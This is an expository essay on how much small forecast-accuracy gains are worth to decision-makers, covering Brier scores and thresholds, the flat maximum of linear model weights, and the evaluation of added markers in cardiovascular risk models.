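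The theorem also depends on the form the information takes. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by how far beliefs move on average, using a class of measures that includes the Brier gain. If the decision-maker gets the information most useful for her decision, within a fixed total amount, the first small amount always has positive marginal value, and marginal value never rises as the total grows. If she gets the least useful information instead, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

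In the table, a gain of 0.0001 is worth $71 to a government 4 points below its threshold. The same gain would be worth about $600,000 if it came as a 1.5% chance of raising the flood probability by 8 points, with a very slight fall otherwise. Forecasters can't control what they find, but they can choose what to study. A study of whether an old dam might fail is more likely to produce an 8-point revision than a routine update of the rainfall statistics.

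### What an average score hides

A Brier score contains no information about anyone's threshold, but it has a precise meaning in terms of decisions. Suppose many users each face an avoidable loss of $1, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Protection costs each user her threshold in dollars, so a user with a threshold of 0.2 would pay 20 cents.

A forecaster announces a 70% chance. Everyone with a threshold below 0.7 buys protection. If the event doesn't happen, they have wasted an average of 24.5 cents across all users. If it does happen, the users with higher thresholds each lose $1 when they could have paid less for protection. Their avoidable losses average 4.5 cents across all users. Doubling these averages gives 0.49 and 0.09, the Brier scores for a 70% forecast in the two cases.

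In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved that essentially every proper score is an average of this kind, and that the scores differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Levinstein explains that the log score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so it suits people whose important decisions depend on telling small probabilities apart. Someone insuring a house, for example, cares a great deal whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 0.01%. Levinstein adds that even the log score isn't a perfect fit for that person, because the difference between one in a million and one in ten million has no practical effect on them.

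So a Brier gain of 0.0004 is worth half that, $0.0002, per dollar of avoidable loss, averaged over evenly spread thresholds. With $1 billion at stake for each user, the average is $200,000, but hardly anyone gets that amount. If the old forecast was 40% and the revisions follow the bell curve, about 99% of the total value goes to the 8% of users whose thresholds are between 36% and 44%. Users with a threshold of 40% get $8 million each.

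Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, treats a forecast's quality and its value to users as separate kinds of goodness. In 1987 he and Martin Ehrendorfer showed that a forecast can become more accurate and less valuable at the same time. Suppose an event happens half the time. One calibrated forecaster says 30% or 70% equally often and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another says 45% nine times in ten and 95% the rest of the time, and has a clearly worse score of 0.2275. A user with a threshold of 80% and $1 billion at stake gets nothing from the more accurate forecaster, who never goes above 70%, but $15 million from the less accurate one. For a user with the same stake and a threshold of 50%, the more accurate forecaster is worth $100 million and the other $45 million.

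NOAA compared a single weather forecast, which predicts that an event will or won't happen, with an ensemble, which runs many slightly different simulations to produce a probability. One day ahead, the ensemble was more valuable to most users, except those whose losses were about two to five times the cost of protection and who should therefore protect at thresholds of 20% to 50%. *Decisions decisions*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, found that the centre's single forecast was no better than long-run frequencies for users with very high or very low thresholds. For example, a forecast of "no" doesn't rule out a 2% risk, which is enough to justify protection for some users.

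*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) recommends plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold, in a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster has the lower loss at every threshold, that forecaster also has the better score under every proper scoring rule. If the two lines cross, the ranking depends on the user. Someone facing a single large decision can compare the losses at her own threshold and ignore the rest. This comparison is less precise, because only cases where the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of her threshold help to distinguish the forecasters, and there may be few of them.

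### Choices that are nearly ties

Delquié (2008), in *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, shows that under quite general conditions, information such as a forecast is worth most to someone who is indifferent between two options, and less as her preference for one of them grows stronger. This may seem strange, because the choice between nearly tied options seems to matter little.

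This objection is partly right. If the true chance of a flood is 42% and the government fails to build, its mistake costs only $20 million on average, or 2% of the damage at stake. The formula already accounts for the low cost of mistakes near a threshold, which is why a forecast with a typical revision of 2 points is worth $8 million to the government rather than hundreds of millions.

However, the options are tied only on average. If the government builds the defences, it will find out within ten years either that it wasted $400 million or that they saved it $600 million more than they cost. At a 40% chance of a flood, the government expects to lose $400 million whether it builds or not. If a clairvoyant told it the outcome in advance, it would build only when a flood was coming, and its expected cost would fall to 40% of $400 million, or $160 million. The clairvoyant is therefore worth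 $240 million, 30 times as much as the forecast.

Even perfect knowledge of the probability would be worth much less than that. Suppose the government's estimates are typically 10 points away from the true chance, as a 50% forecast is for the 60:40 football match. A forecaster at the predictability ceiling, who knew the true chance exactly, would be worth $40 million, a sixth of the clairvoyant's value. The remaining $200 million depends on things nobody can find out in time.

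The government should compare the value of the forecast with its price rather than with the value of a clairvoyant's knowledge, which nobody can buy. Total error was a poor yardstick for football forecasts for the same reason. A gain of 0.0004 removes less than 0.2% of the government's expected Brier score of 0.24, but because of the square root it provides over 3% of the value of knowing the outcome. At a price of $1 million, the forecast is well worth buying for a government that puts the chance of a flood at 40%, but it is worth only about $7,600 to one that puts the chance at 34%.

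## When a more accurate model changes almost nothing

Many small accuracy gains come from replacing a simple statistical model with a better one that uses the same data. The gain is often much smaller than you might expect from the difference between the models, because accuracy falls very slowly as a model's settings move away from the best ones. The region around the best model where even large changes to the settings reduce accuracy very little is called a flat maximum.

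The expected Brier score worsens only by the square of the forecaster's error in the probability, so a small error has almost no effect on it. Any smooth measure of performance behaves like this near its best point, because the curve is level there and the loss grows with the square of the distance from it.

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, found that paying people for accurate judgments in experiments gave them only a weak incentive, because they could stray a long way from the best response and lose hardly any money. Payments based on proper scoring rules had the same weakness. Lovie and Lovie (1986), in *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction*, saw this insensitivity as an advantage for forecasters, who can choose a model for its cost or simplicity without giving up much accuracy.

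### Why the weights matter so little

A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds the results. A university might predict students' grades by adding a test score and a school grade, with the test score counting double. The total is called an index, and its correlation with the outcome is called its validity.

Suppose one index uses the best possible weights and another uses different weights on the same predictors. The second index's validity equals the best index's validity multiplied by the correlation between the two indexes. The proof is short:

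- The best index leaves an error, the part of the outcome it fails to predict. This error has no correlation with any of the predictors, since otherwise a change in the weights would reduce it.
- The second index is a sum of the same predictors, so it has no correlation with the error either. It can covary with the outcome only through the best index.
- The second index's covariance with the outcome therefore equals its covariance with the best index. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the covariances into correlations and gives the product rule.

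Suppose two predictors, each with variance 1, have a correlation of 0.5, and the best weights are 2:1. Equal weights get the ratio wrong by a factor of two, but the two weighted sums have a covariance of 4.5 and variances of 7 and 3, so they correlate at 4.5/√21, or about 0.98. If the best weighted sum correlates with the outcome at 0.30, the equally weighted sum correlates with it at about 0.295.

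If the event happens half the time and its probability rises linearly with the index, the better weights improve the Brier score by 0.0008. That corresponds to typically changing a forecast by 2.8 percentage points, and confirming the improvement would take about 5,000 cases.

Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, worked out how this depends on the number of predictors and the correlations between them. On average, the squared correlation between the best index and the equal-weight one is about

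1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

where v is the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean, and α measures how far the predictors move together. If there are k predictors with an average correlation of r, α is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Suppose the best weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, so that some predictors matter a great deal and others hardly at all. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the two indexes correlate at 0.87. With ten predictors that have an average correlation of 0.3, they correlate at 0.97.

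### Equal weights against experts and regression

Regression finds the weights that best fit past data. The psychologist Robyn Dawes called a linear model "improper" if its weights came from anywhere else. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he summarised five comparisons that he and Bernard Corrigan had published in 1974. For each comparison, they generated 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only whether each predictor counted for or against the outcome. The figures are correlations with the outcome.

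| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
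| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every row, and equal weights did better still. Dawes also built linear models of the judges' own decisions. These models beat the judges, apparently because a formula applies the same policy every time, but overall they did no better than random weights. So Dawes thought the judges' skill lay in knowing which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, rather than in weighing the evidence.

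In his most famous example, retold in Harford's *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026), the model was how often a couple had sex minus how often they argued. In 40 of 42 cases, the sign of the difference matched the couple's own account of whether they were happy. The sample is tiny, but an expert would struggle to improve much on that result by adjusting the weights.

Equal weights also beat regression in three of the four rows that allow a comparison. Regression finds the best weights for the sample it has, but in a small sample, some of the pattern it fits is luck, which won't recur. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, points out that a few unusual cases can also pull the fitted weights a long way off. Equal weights avoid both problems because they don't depend on the data.

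Regression therefore predicts better than equal weights only when the sample is large enough that errors in the fitted weights reduce accuracy less than equal weighting does. In the 2:1 example, regression must estimate one extra number, the ratio of the weights. On average, this reduces the share of variance explained by about the unexplained share divided by the number of cases. With a validity of 0.30, the unexplained share is 0.91 and equal weights lose 0.0032 of the variance, so regression needs about 280 cases to match equal weights. With a validity of 0.60, it needs about 50. Dawes's rule of thumb was 15 to 20 cases per predictor, or 30 to 40 here, which is far too few when the outcome is mostly noise.

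The success of equal weights in the grades study is unsurprising, because it had 90 students and ten predictors, or only nine cases per predictor. In the diagnosis study, which had 861 patients and 11 predictors, regression easily outperformed equal weights.

Wainer made the boldest claim for equal weights, concluding that unequal weights are very rarely needed. He calculated that if k uncorrelated predictors have true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, giving each a weight of 0.5 would lose less than k/96 of the variance on average. The correct figure is k/48, because the average squared error in each weight is 1/48. Rozeboom credits James Laughlin with correcting the theorem, and adds that its assumptions can't hold for more than three predictors, since four would explain more than 100% of the variance. With three predictors, equal weights would explain 75% of the variance and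 the best weights 81%. That loss is still modest, but Wainer's conclusion goes well beyond what he proved. *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression* (Laughlin, 1979) reports that Wainer later moderated it, and proposes a compromise that starts from equal weights and adjusts them to the data, so that they move further apart as the sample grows.

### From weights to whole models

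The statistician David Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that modern machine-learning methods add little in practice, even though they can fit curves, thresholds and combinations of predictors that a linear model misses. For ten standard data sets, he compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s, with the best result he could find in the literature. The old method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class.

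Hand thought that even the remaining gain was partly an illusion. Researchers test a model on data that resemble the data they built it on, but a bank uses its credit model on later applicants, under different economic conditions. The bank has repayment records only for the people it accepted. Its definition of a bad loan, such as three missed payments, is somewhat arbitrary and may change. Each of these problems can easily reduce accuracy by more than the sophisticated method improved it, and the reduction may be larger for a model fitted closely to the old data.

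His percentages can mislead, for the same reason as percentages of the total error in football forecasts. In one of the ten data sets, where the task is to classify small patches of an image, the old method achieved 91% of the possible improvement. But it made errors in 8.3% of cases and the best method in only 1.4%, so someone who pays for each error would save more than 80% by switching. Image patches contain little noise, so a better method can still remove most of the remaining errors. Hand's argument is more convincing for loans and illnesses, where much of the outcome depends on things that nobody recorded.

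The largest test of this kind on human lives was the Fragile Families Challenge. Salganik and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

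The best models explained about 20% of the variance in hardship and grades, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were slightly better than a benchmark regression with four predictors: the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

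This looks like a flat maximum, but the challenge doesn't establish the predictability ceiling. The teams could train their models on only half of the families, which is few for 13,000 variables, so some real patterns may have been too weak for the models to learn. Models trained on a larger study with the same questions might predict better. The result is stronger evidence about what extra modelling effort can achieve with a data set of that size than about the ceiling itself.

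Computer scientists use the term "Rashomon set" for the models that perform almost as well as the best one. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In linear models this set is always large. Waller shows in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* that with three or more predictors, for any set of weights other than the best one, infinitely many other sets fit the data equally well.

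Noise enlarges the Rashomon set. In the 2:1 example with a validity of 0.30, any ratio from about 0.9:1 to 6.6:1 has a Brier score within 0.001 of the best. With a validity of 0.90, that range would narrow to about 1.5:1 to 2.7:1. Semenova, Rudin and colleagues (2023) describe a further effect in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. Noise makes complex models vary more from sample to sample, so they do worse when the analyst tests them on fresh data. The analyst then switches to a simpler type of model, and among simpler models a larger proportion are close to the best. Semenova and Rudin had argued earlier that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model, so an analyst who sees very different methods performing alike has good reason to look for one.

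Newer AI methods can extract more from small tables of data. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial data sets. With its default settings, it scored 0.939 on average across a set of classification tasks, and the best rival scored 0.752. These scores were rescaled so that the best method on each data set scored 1 and the worst scored 0, which can make small differences look large. If the methods' raw scores on some task ranged from 0.80 to 0.82, a rescaled lead of 0.187 would be a raw difference of less than 0.004. TabPFN is clearly a better method, but the rescaled scores don't show how much its predictions would change anyone's decisions.

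### Where the flat maximum ends

The weights matter much more when the predictors conflict, meaning that people who look good on one tend to look bad on another. The table shows how the 2:1 example changes with the correlation between the predictors.

| Correlation between the predictors | Correlation between the indexes | Validity with equal weights (best is 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.295 |
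| 0 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.260 |
| −0.8 | 0.71 | 0.212 |

When two predictors conflict strongly, adding them with equal weights cancels most of the information in both. This may explain why equal weights lost about a quarter of the regression's validity in the diagnosis study. The predictors were scales from a personality questionnaire, and patients in severe distress tend to score high on most of them. Scales that point towards neurosis therefore rise with scales that point towards psychosis, and the two groups conflict when the model counts one for the diagnosis and the other against it.

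The choice of weights can matter even when the predictors' average correlation is positive. Rozeboom's main criticism of earlier work was that the formula gives only an average over possible weights, and particular weights can produce a much lower correlation. Suppose five predictors measure ability and five measure diligence, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and none between the groups. If only ability affects the outcome, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.91 between the equal-weight index and the ability-only index. The true correlation is 0.71, because half of the equal-weight index measures diligence.

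Interactions between predictors cause less trouble than one might expect, as long as each predictor always shifts the outcome in the same direction. In the ellipse experiment, the true value came from multiplying the ellipse's features in pairs, and simple addition still achieved a correlation of 0.97. Addition fails when one predictor reverses the effect of another. If a drug cures patients who have a certain gene and harms those who don't, and half the patients have the gene, then the drug may not predict recovery on its own, and neither may the gene. No weighted sum of the two would help, but a model that lets the drug's effect depend on the gene could be very accurate.

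The flat maximum also applies only to the information already in the model, so a new variable can help when no reweighting of the old ones would. Wolfram (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Cognition and Education Close to or Better than Genomics or Expert Assessment*, used language models to analyse short essays that British children wrote at age 11. The essays predicted the children's cognitive ability about as well as teachers' assessments did, and better than genetic data. A model that combined all three sources explained 38% of the differences in how far the children later went in education. The Fragile Families teams didn't predict that outcome, so the results aren't directly comparable. But much of the language models' contribution was to turn handwritten essays into usable data, which a better formula for the existing variables could not have done.

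Some variables matter enormously, but only in a few cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A model correctly gives him a high chance of going this week, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are so rare that adding them to the model would barely change its average accuracy, though anyone who knows about this one should still ignore the model's forecast for him.

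Two nearly identical indexes can also rank different applicants highest. If a university admits the top 1% of applicants, and scores on both indexes follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.98 means that about a fifth of those admitted under one index would miss out under the other. Average performance would barely change. With a validity of 0.30, students admitted using the best weights would later perform 0.80 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.79 for those admitted using equal weights. But the choice of index would matter to the applicants who lost their places, and a university that has to justify individual decisions can't treat the two as interchangeable.

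Finally, a small gain in accuracy can matter when the stakes are large or the forecast is used many times. The better weights in the 2:1 example improved the Brier score by only 0.0008, but a typical revision of 2.8 percentage points would be worth about $11 million to a government that is undecided about its flood defences and has $1 billion at stake. For a lender who applies the same index to many thousands of loans, gains that would be trivial on any one loan can also add up.

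### Choosing the simple model

The simple model should be the default when the outcome is noisy, the sample is small and the predictors mostly agree. Before adopting a complex model, a user can estimate how much accuracy it might add by running both models on her current cases and comparing their probabilities, without waiting for any outcomes. If the complex model is calibrated and uses all the information in the simple one, its Brier gain is the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities.

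She should then work out what that gain is worth at her own threshold and compare it with everything extra the complex model requires, including data, staff to maintain it and effort to explain its results.

If the complex model still looks worth buying, the next step is to test both models on cases more recent than any used to build them, since an advantage that depended on old conditions may have disappeared. Few organisations have enough cases to confirm a very small gain. The rest should take it on trust only if it would be worth far more than the model costs.

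## Valuing a gain in a medical risk model

A new variable can improve a forecast when reweighting the old ones can't, and medical researchers often propose new variables. Doctors decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol, partly with a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The standard formulas use age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, and some add diabetes. Researchers want to know whether adding another marker, such as a protein in the blood or a genetic score, would improve the choice of whom to treat.

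A government deciding about flood defences may be so far from its threshold that a better forecast would not change its decision. A health service applies its treatment threshold to millions of people, and some of them are always close to it, so even a small gain in accuracy will change some treatments. The service has to decide whether those changes justify also testing all the people whose treatment stays the same.

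### Why a strong marker barely moves the C-statistic

Medical papers usually report accuracy as a C-statistic, the chance that a risk model ranks a random person who has the event above a random person who does not. Many papers call it the C-index or the AUC, for "area under the curve". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The C-statistic depends only on the ranking. Cook (2007) points out in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* that a model would have a perfect C-statistic if it gave 52% to everyone who later fell ill and 51% to everyone else, though no doctor could use its probabilities.

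A marker can be strongly associated with a disease and still rank people badly. Epidemiologists often measure the association with an odds ratio, the odds of having the marker among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. They normally consider an odds ratio of 3 large. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance*, calculate that if such a marker flags 10% of healthy people, it finds only 25% of those with the disease. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 have the disease, it flags 25 patients and 90 healthy people. The other 75 patients lack the marker, as do most of the healthy people, so its C-statistic is only 0.575.

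A second marker often adds even less. CA-19-9, a blood marker for pancreatic cancer, detects 68% of cases if doctors accept false alarms in 5% of healthy people. Adding CA-125 raises this to 71%, even though CA-125 has an odds ratio of about 2.5 after adjusting for CA-19-9.

Pepe and colleagues conclude that markers like these are poor at telling the sick from the healthy. Cook accepts their calculations but thinks the C-statistic is the wrong test for a model that guides treatment. A marker that triples a patient's risk might raise it from 1% to 3%, which would not change treatment, or from 8% to 24%, which would have changed the treatment recommended by American guidelines at the time. In her analysis of 26,901 women in the Women's Health Study, a model with age, blood pressure and smoking had a C-statistic of 0.76. Adding any one measure of cholesterol raised it only to 0.77, so a researcher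 who required a bigger rise would have left cholesterol out.

The C-statistic also has a ceiling well below 1 when chance decides much of the outcome. If the average risk is 10% and only 1% of people have a risk above 40%, Cook calculates that a perfectly calibrated model can reach a C-statistic of at most 0.76. A model that scores 0.72 in such a population may have little room to improve. But nobody can observe how widely people's true risks vary, and a better marker might show that they vary more than they seem to.

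### Net benefit

To value a change in treatment, you have to weigh the patients a model finds against the people it flags needlessly. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to do this using only the data that researchers already have from testing the model. Net benefit is true positives minus false positives, the latter weighted by the harm the decision threshold implies, per person assessed:

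net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people assessed and t is the threshold. As with flood defences, the threshold reflects how bad one mistake is compared with the other, here a needless treatment compared with a missed one. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10% accepts up to nine needless treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

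Suppose two models assess the same 1,000 people, and the threshold is 10%.

| Model | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 200 | 0.060 − 0.200/9 = 0.0378 |
| With the new marker | 63 | 195 | 0.063 − 0.195/9 = 0.0413 |

The marker adds about 3.6 net cases per 1,000 people, so the health service must test about 281 people for each extra net case. Baker, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2012) call this number the test tradeoff, the minimum number of tests that someone must be willing to trade for one true positive for the marker to be worth measuring. A cheap blood test would probably be worth doing at 281 tests per extra net case, but a risky or painful procedure would not.

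Finding a case does not always prevent an event. If treatment prevents one event in five, the service needs roughly 1,400 tests for each event prevented.

Baker, Schuit and colleagues (2014), in *How to interpret a small increase in AUC*, applied the test tradeoff to women in labour who were deciding whether to have an early caesarean to avoid a riskier emergency operation later. Adding measurements taken during labour raised the model's C-statistic by only 0.02. Depending on the threshold, staff would have to take these measurements for 68 to 124 women to gain one more correct prediction. The researchers considered this worthwhile because the measurements were non-invasive.

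Thresholds differ between doctors and patients, so a decision curve plots net benefit across a range of them, much as a Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's losses. It also shows the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. If 100 of the 1,000 people in the example have the disease, treating everyone has a net benefit of zero at a 10% threshold, like treating no one. The old model is therefore worth 0.0378 compared with no model, and the new marker adds less than a tenth of that.

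*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical study of a risk model for men who might need a prostate biopsy. For a doctor who would biopsy any man with at least a 10% risk of dangerous cancer, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any dangerous cancers. But a doctor who would biopsy at a 2% risk should ignore the model and offer everyone a biopsy.

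They also argue that someone choosing between two models should pick the one with the higher net benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, just as a commuter should take the bus route that has been quicker on average. This makes sense when both models cost the same. A health service deciding whether to pay for a new test has more reason to ask whether the gain is real.

Unlike the C-statistic, net benefit depends on calibration. Dividing every forecast by ten would leave the C-statistic unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and go home. Some AI models are also miscalibrated, though less severely. *BIMS-GA* (2026) used machine learning to develop a panel of biomarkers for pancreatic cancer and tried five methods of turning the markers into probabilities. Two of the five gave badly calibrated probabilities, though the C-statistics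 differed by less than 0.05. The paper therefore judged the panel by its calibration and its decision curve. Acting on the panel was better than the default strategies at every threshold the paper examined.

That result applies to a sample that deliberately included a high proportion of tumours. In that sample, a positive result meant a 90% chance of cancer. The chance would be 46% where 10% of people have the disease, and 29% where 5% have it. By the same calculation, it would be only about 7% where 1% have it. A doctor with a 10% threshold would then do more harm than good by acting on every positive result.

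### The net reclassification index

Because the C-statistic changes so little, many researchers also report the net reclassification index. Among people who had the event, they take the proportion whose estimated risk rose when the marker was added and subtract the proportion whose risk fell. Among people who did not, they subtract the proportion whose risk rose from the proportion whose risk fell. The index is the sum of these two differences, so it can't exceed 2. One version counts only changes that move a person between categories such as "low" and "high" risk, while the category-free version counts every change, however small.

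The category-free version can be high for a useless marker. Suppose an old model correctly gives 1,000 people a 5% risk and another 1,000 a 15% risk. Researchers then add a marker that is pure noise and fit the new model to a small sample. The small sample makes the new forecasts too extreme, so the two groups get 4% and 17%.

- Of the 200 people who have the event, 150 are in the higher-risk group and their estimates rise. The other 50 see theirs fall. This contributes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.
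- Of the 1,800 who don't have the event, 950 are in the lower-risk group and their estimates fall, while the other 850 see theirs rise. This contributes about 0.06.

The Brier score is worse, the ranking is the same and nobody has crossed a 10% threshold, yet the index is 0.56, which looks like a large improvement. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* warns that a positive category-free index may mislead and recommends starting with a standard test of whether the marker improves the model's fit.

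Researchers still use the reclassification index. *Benchmarking inflammation-nutrition and TyG-related indices for 5-year mortality risk* (2026) added a combination of two biomarkers to a model that predicts deaths among people with sleep apnoea. The C-statistic rose from 0.817 to 0.835, which was not significant (p = 0.108), but the reclassification index was highly significant (p < 0.001). The markers may well contain some information, since they also passed the test of fit. But a doctor can't tell from the index whether measuring them would lead to better treatment.

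The category version is closer to real decisions, but it gives equal weight to percentages of two groups that may differ greatly in size. *Combined clinical, metabolomic, and polygenic scores for cardiovascular risk prediction* (Ritchie, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied 297,463 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. Of these, 8,919 had a heart attack, stroke or other cardiovascular event within ten years. Adding a large set of markers correctly moved a net 16.66% of them into a higher risk category, but it also moved up a net 3.11% of the people who had no event. Those percentages represent about 1,500 and 9,000 people respectively, or about six extra false alarms for each extra case. That ratio is acceptable at a 10% risk threshold, where the limit is nine false alarms per case, but it would not be at a 20% threshold, where the limit is four.

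### Inflammation markers and genetic scores

*C-Reactive Protein, Fibrinogen, and Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* (Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration, 2012) combined 52 studies covering 246,669 people with no history of cardiovascular disease. Two blood proteins associated with inflammation, C-reactive protein and fibrinogen, raised the C-statistic by 0.0039 and 0.0027 respectively. HDL cholesterol, which was already in the standard models, had added 0.0050.

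The collaboration then modelled 100,000 adults under American guidelines that recommended statins at a ten-year risk of 20%. Of these, 13,199 had a risk between 10% and 20% and no other reason to take statins. Measuring C-reactive protein would move 690 of them above the threshold, and about 151 of the 690 would have an event without statins. If statins prevent a fifth of events, treating the 690 would prevent about 30, or one for every 440 people tested.

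Sun, Pennells and colleagues (2021), in *Polygenic risk scores in cardiovascular risk prediction*, did a similar analysis for polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of very many genetic variants. In 306,654 UK Biobank volunteers, scores for heart disease and stroke raised the C-statistic from 0.710 to 0.722, three times the gain from C-reactive protein in the same people. Because volunteers are healthier than average, the researchers adjusted the risks using the records of 2.1 million patients, then applied the British threshold of 10%.

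The table shows both studies' results per 100,000 adults. The last column applies the net benefit formula to their figures.

| Marker and people tested | Gain in C-statistic | People reclassified | Tests per event prevented | Tests per net case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein, 13,199 at intermediate risk | 0.0039 | 690 up | 440 | about 810 |
| Fibrinogen, 13,199 at intermediate risk | 0.0027 | 625 up | 490 | about 1,170 |
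| Polygenic scores, 23,973 at intermediate risk | 0.012 | 3,115 up | 336 | about 470 |
| Polygenic scores, all 100,000 | 0.012 | 3,128 up, 3,405 down | 5,747 | about 780 |

The net figures are much less favourable to the targeted programmes. For C-reactive protein, 539 of the 690 newly treated people would never have had an event. At a 20% threshold, four such unnecessary treatments offset one case found, so the 151 cases found amount to a net gain of about 16.

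Net benefit also changes the comparison between targeted and universal testing. Sun and colleagues describe targeted testing as almost 15 times as efficient, because universal testing also moves people below the treatment threshold, including 271 who would go on to have an event. But universal testing also spares another 3,134 people a treatment they didn't need, which a count of events prevented leaves out. Measured by net benefit, targeted testing is only about 1.7 times as efficient, and universal testing produces two and a half times as much total benefit.

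More markers produce a larger gain. Ritchie and colleagues started with SCORE2, the model that European guidelines recommend, and added polygenic scores, 11 standard laboratory measurements and scores that machine learning had derived from 106 substances in the blood. This raised the C-statistic from 0.719 to 0.743. For the laboratory measurements, machine learning gave much smaller improvements than ordinary regression. In the researchers' model of the British population, 36,054 of every 100,000 people are at medium risk. Retesting them would raise the number of events prevented from 229 to 413, or one extra event prevented for every 196 people retested.

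American results from adding polygenic scores are mixed. The review *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* (2026) reports that a polygenic score raised the C-statistic of an older American model from 0.76 to 0.78 in one large group, but gave no significant improvement among middle-aged white participants in two others. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations, which estimate 10- and 30-year risk, do not routinely include polygenic scores, according to *Polygenic Risk Scores in Cardiovascular Prevention* (2026).

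### Better tests or more treatment

The case for testing is that small gains add up across a population. Sun and colleagues estimate that targeted polygenic testing would prevent 72 events per 100,000 adults over ten years, or 7,200 in a population of 10 million. At their price of about £25 per test, testing would cost roughly £8,400 per event prevented, excluding statins and staff. Each person needs the test only once, and doctors could also use the result to estimate the risk of other diseases.

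But much of the benefit in these models comes from treating more people, which doesn't require a new test. When Ritchie and colleagues used SCORE2 alone to choose the same number of additional people for treatment, the number of events prevented rose from 229 to 354. So lowering the threshold could prevent 125 of the 184 extra events that the full set of markers would prevent. The markers themselves accounted for the other 59, or about one event for every 610 people tested. They also made treatment more efficient, since doctors would have to prescribe statins to 22 people to prevent one event, compared with 26 when using SCORE2 alone.

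A different treatment rule can have a larger effect than any of these markers. British guidelines use another model, QRISK3, with a 10% threshold. Ritchie and colleagues calculate that this rule would put 28,005 people per 100,000 on statins, compared with 4,669 under SCORE2 and the European thresholds, with 34 people treated for each event prevented. That implies about 820 events prevented, twice as many as SCORE2 with every marker added, but with six times as many people taking statins as under SCORE2 alone.

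Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm, cost and inconvenience statins cause. If a 10% threshold reflects these correctly, treating someone whose risk is 11% is only slightly better than not treating them, and raising someone's estimate from 9% to 11% achieves little. If statins are so safe and cheap that treating someone at 11% is clearly right, treating someone at 9% is probably right too, and the threshold should be lower. Either way, counting the events prevented exaggerates the value of moving people just across the threshold. The markers are most valuable for people whose estimates change a lot.

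Health services can also prevent events by getting more eligible people to take their statins. In Sun and colleagues' model, treating everyone who already qualifies would prevent 1,011 events per 100,000 adults, compared with the 72 that polygenic testing adds. Both figures assume that every eligible person takes the drug. If only half do, testing prevents about 36 events, and a health service could get the same result by raising uptake from 50% to just under 54% among people who already qualify. A reminder scheme might achieve that for less money than testing, though the service could also use both.

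### Modelled and proven benefits

All these counts of prevented events come from models. The researchers observed who fell ill, then assumed that doctors would follow the guidelines, patients would take their statins and the drugs would prevent a fifth of events. Statin trials support the last assumption well. It may be cautious for this group, since *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* reports that people with the highest genetic risk benefited most in those trials. The assumptions about behaviour are weaker. The models also rely almost entirely on data from people of European ancestry, for whom polygenic scores work best.

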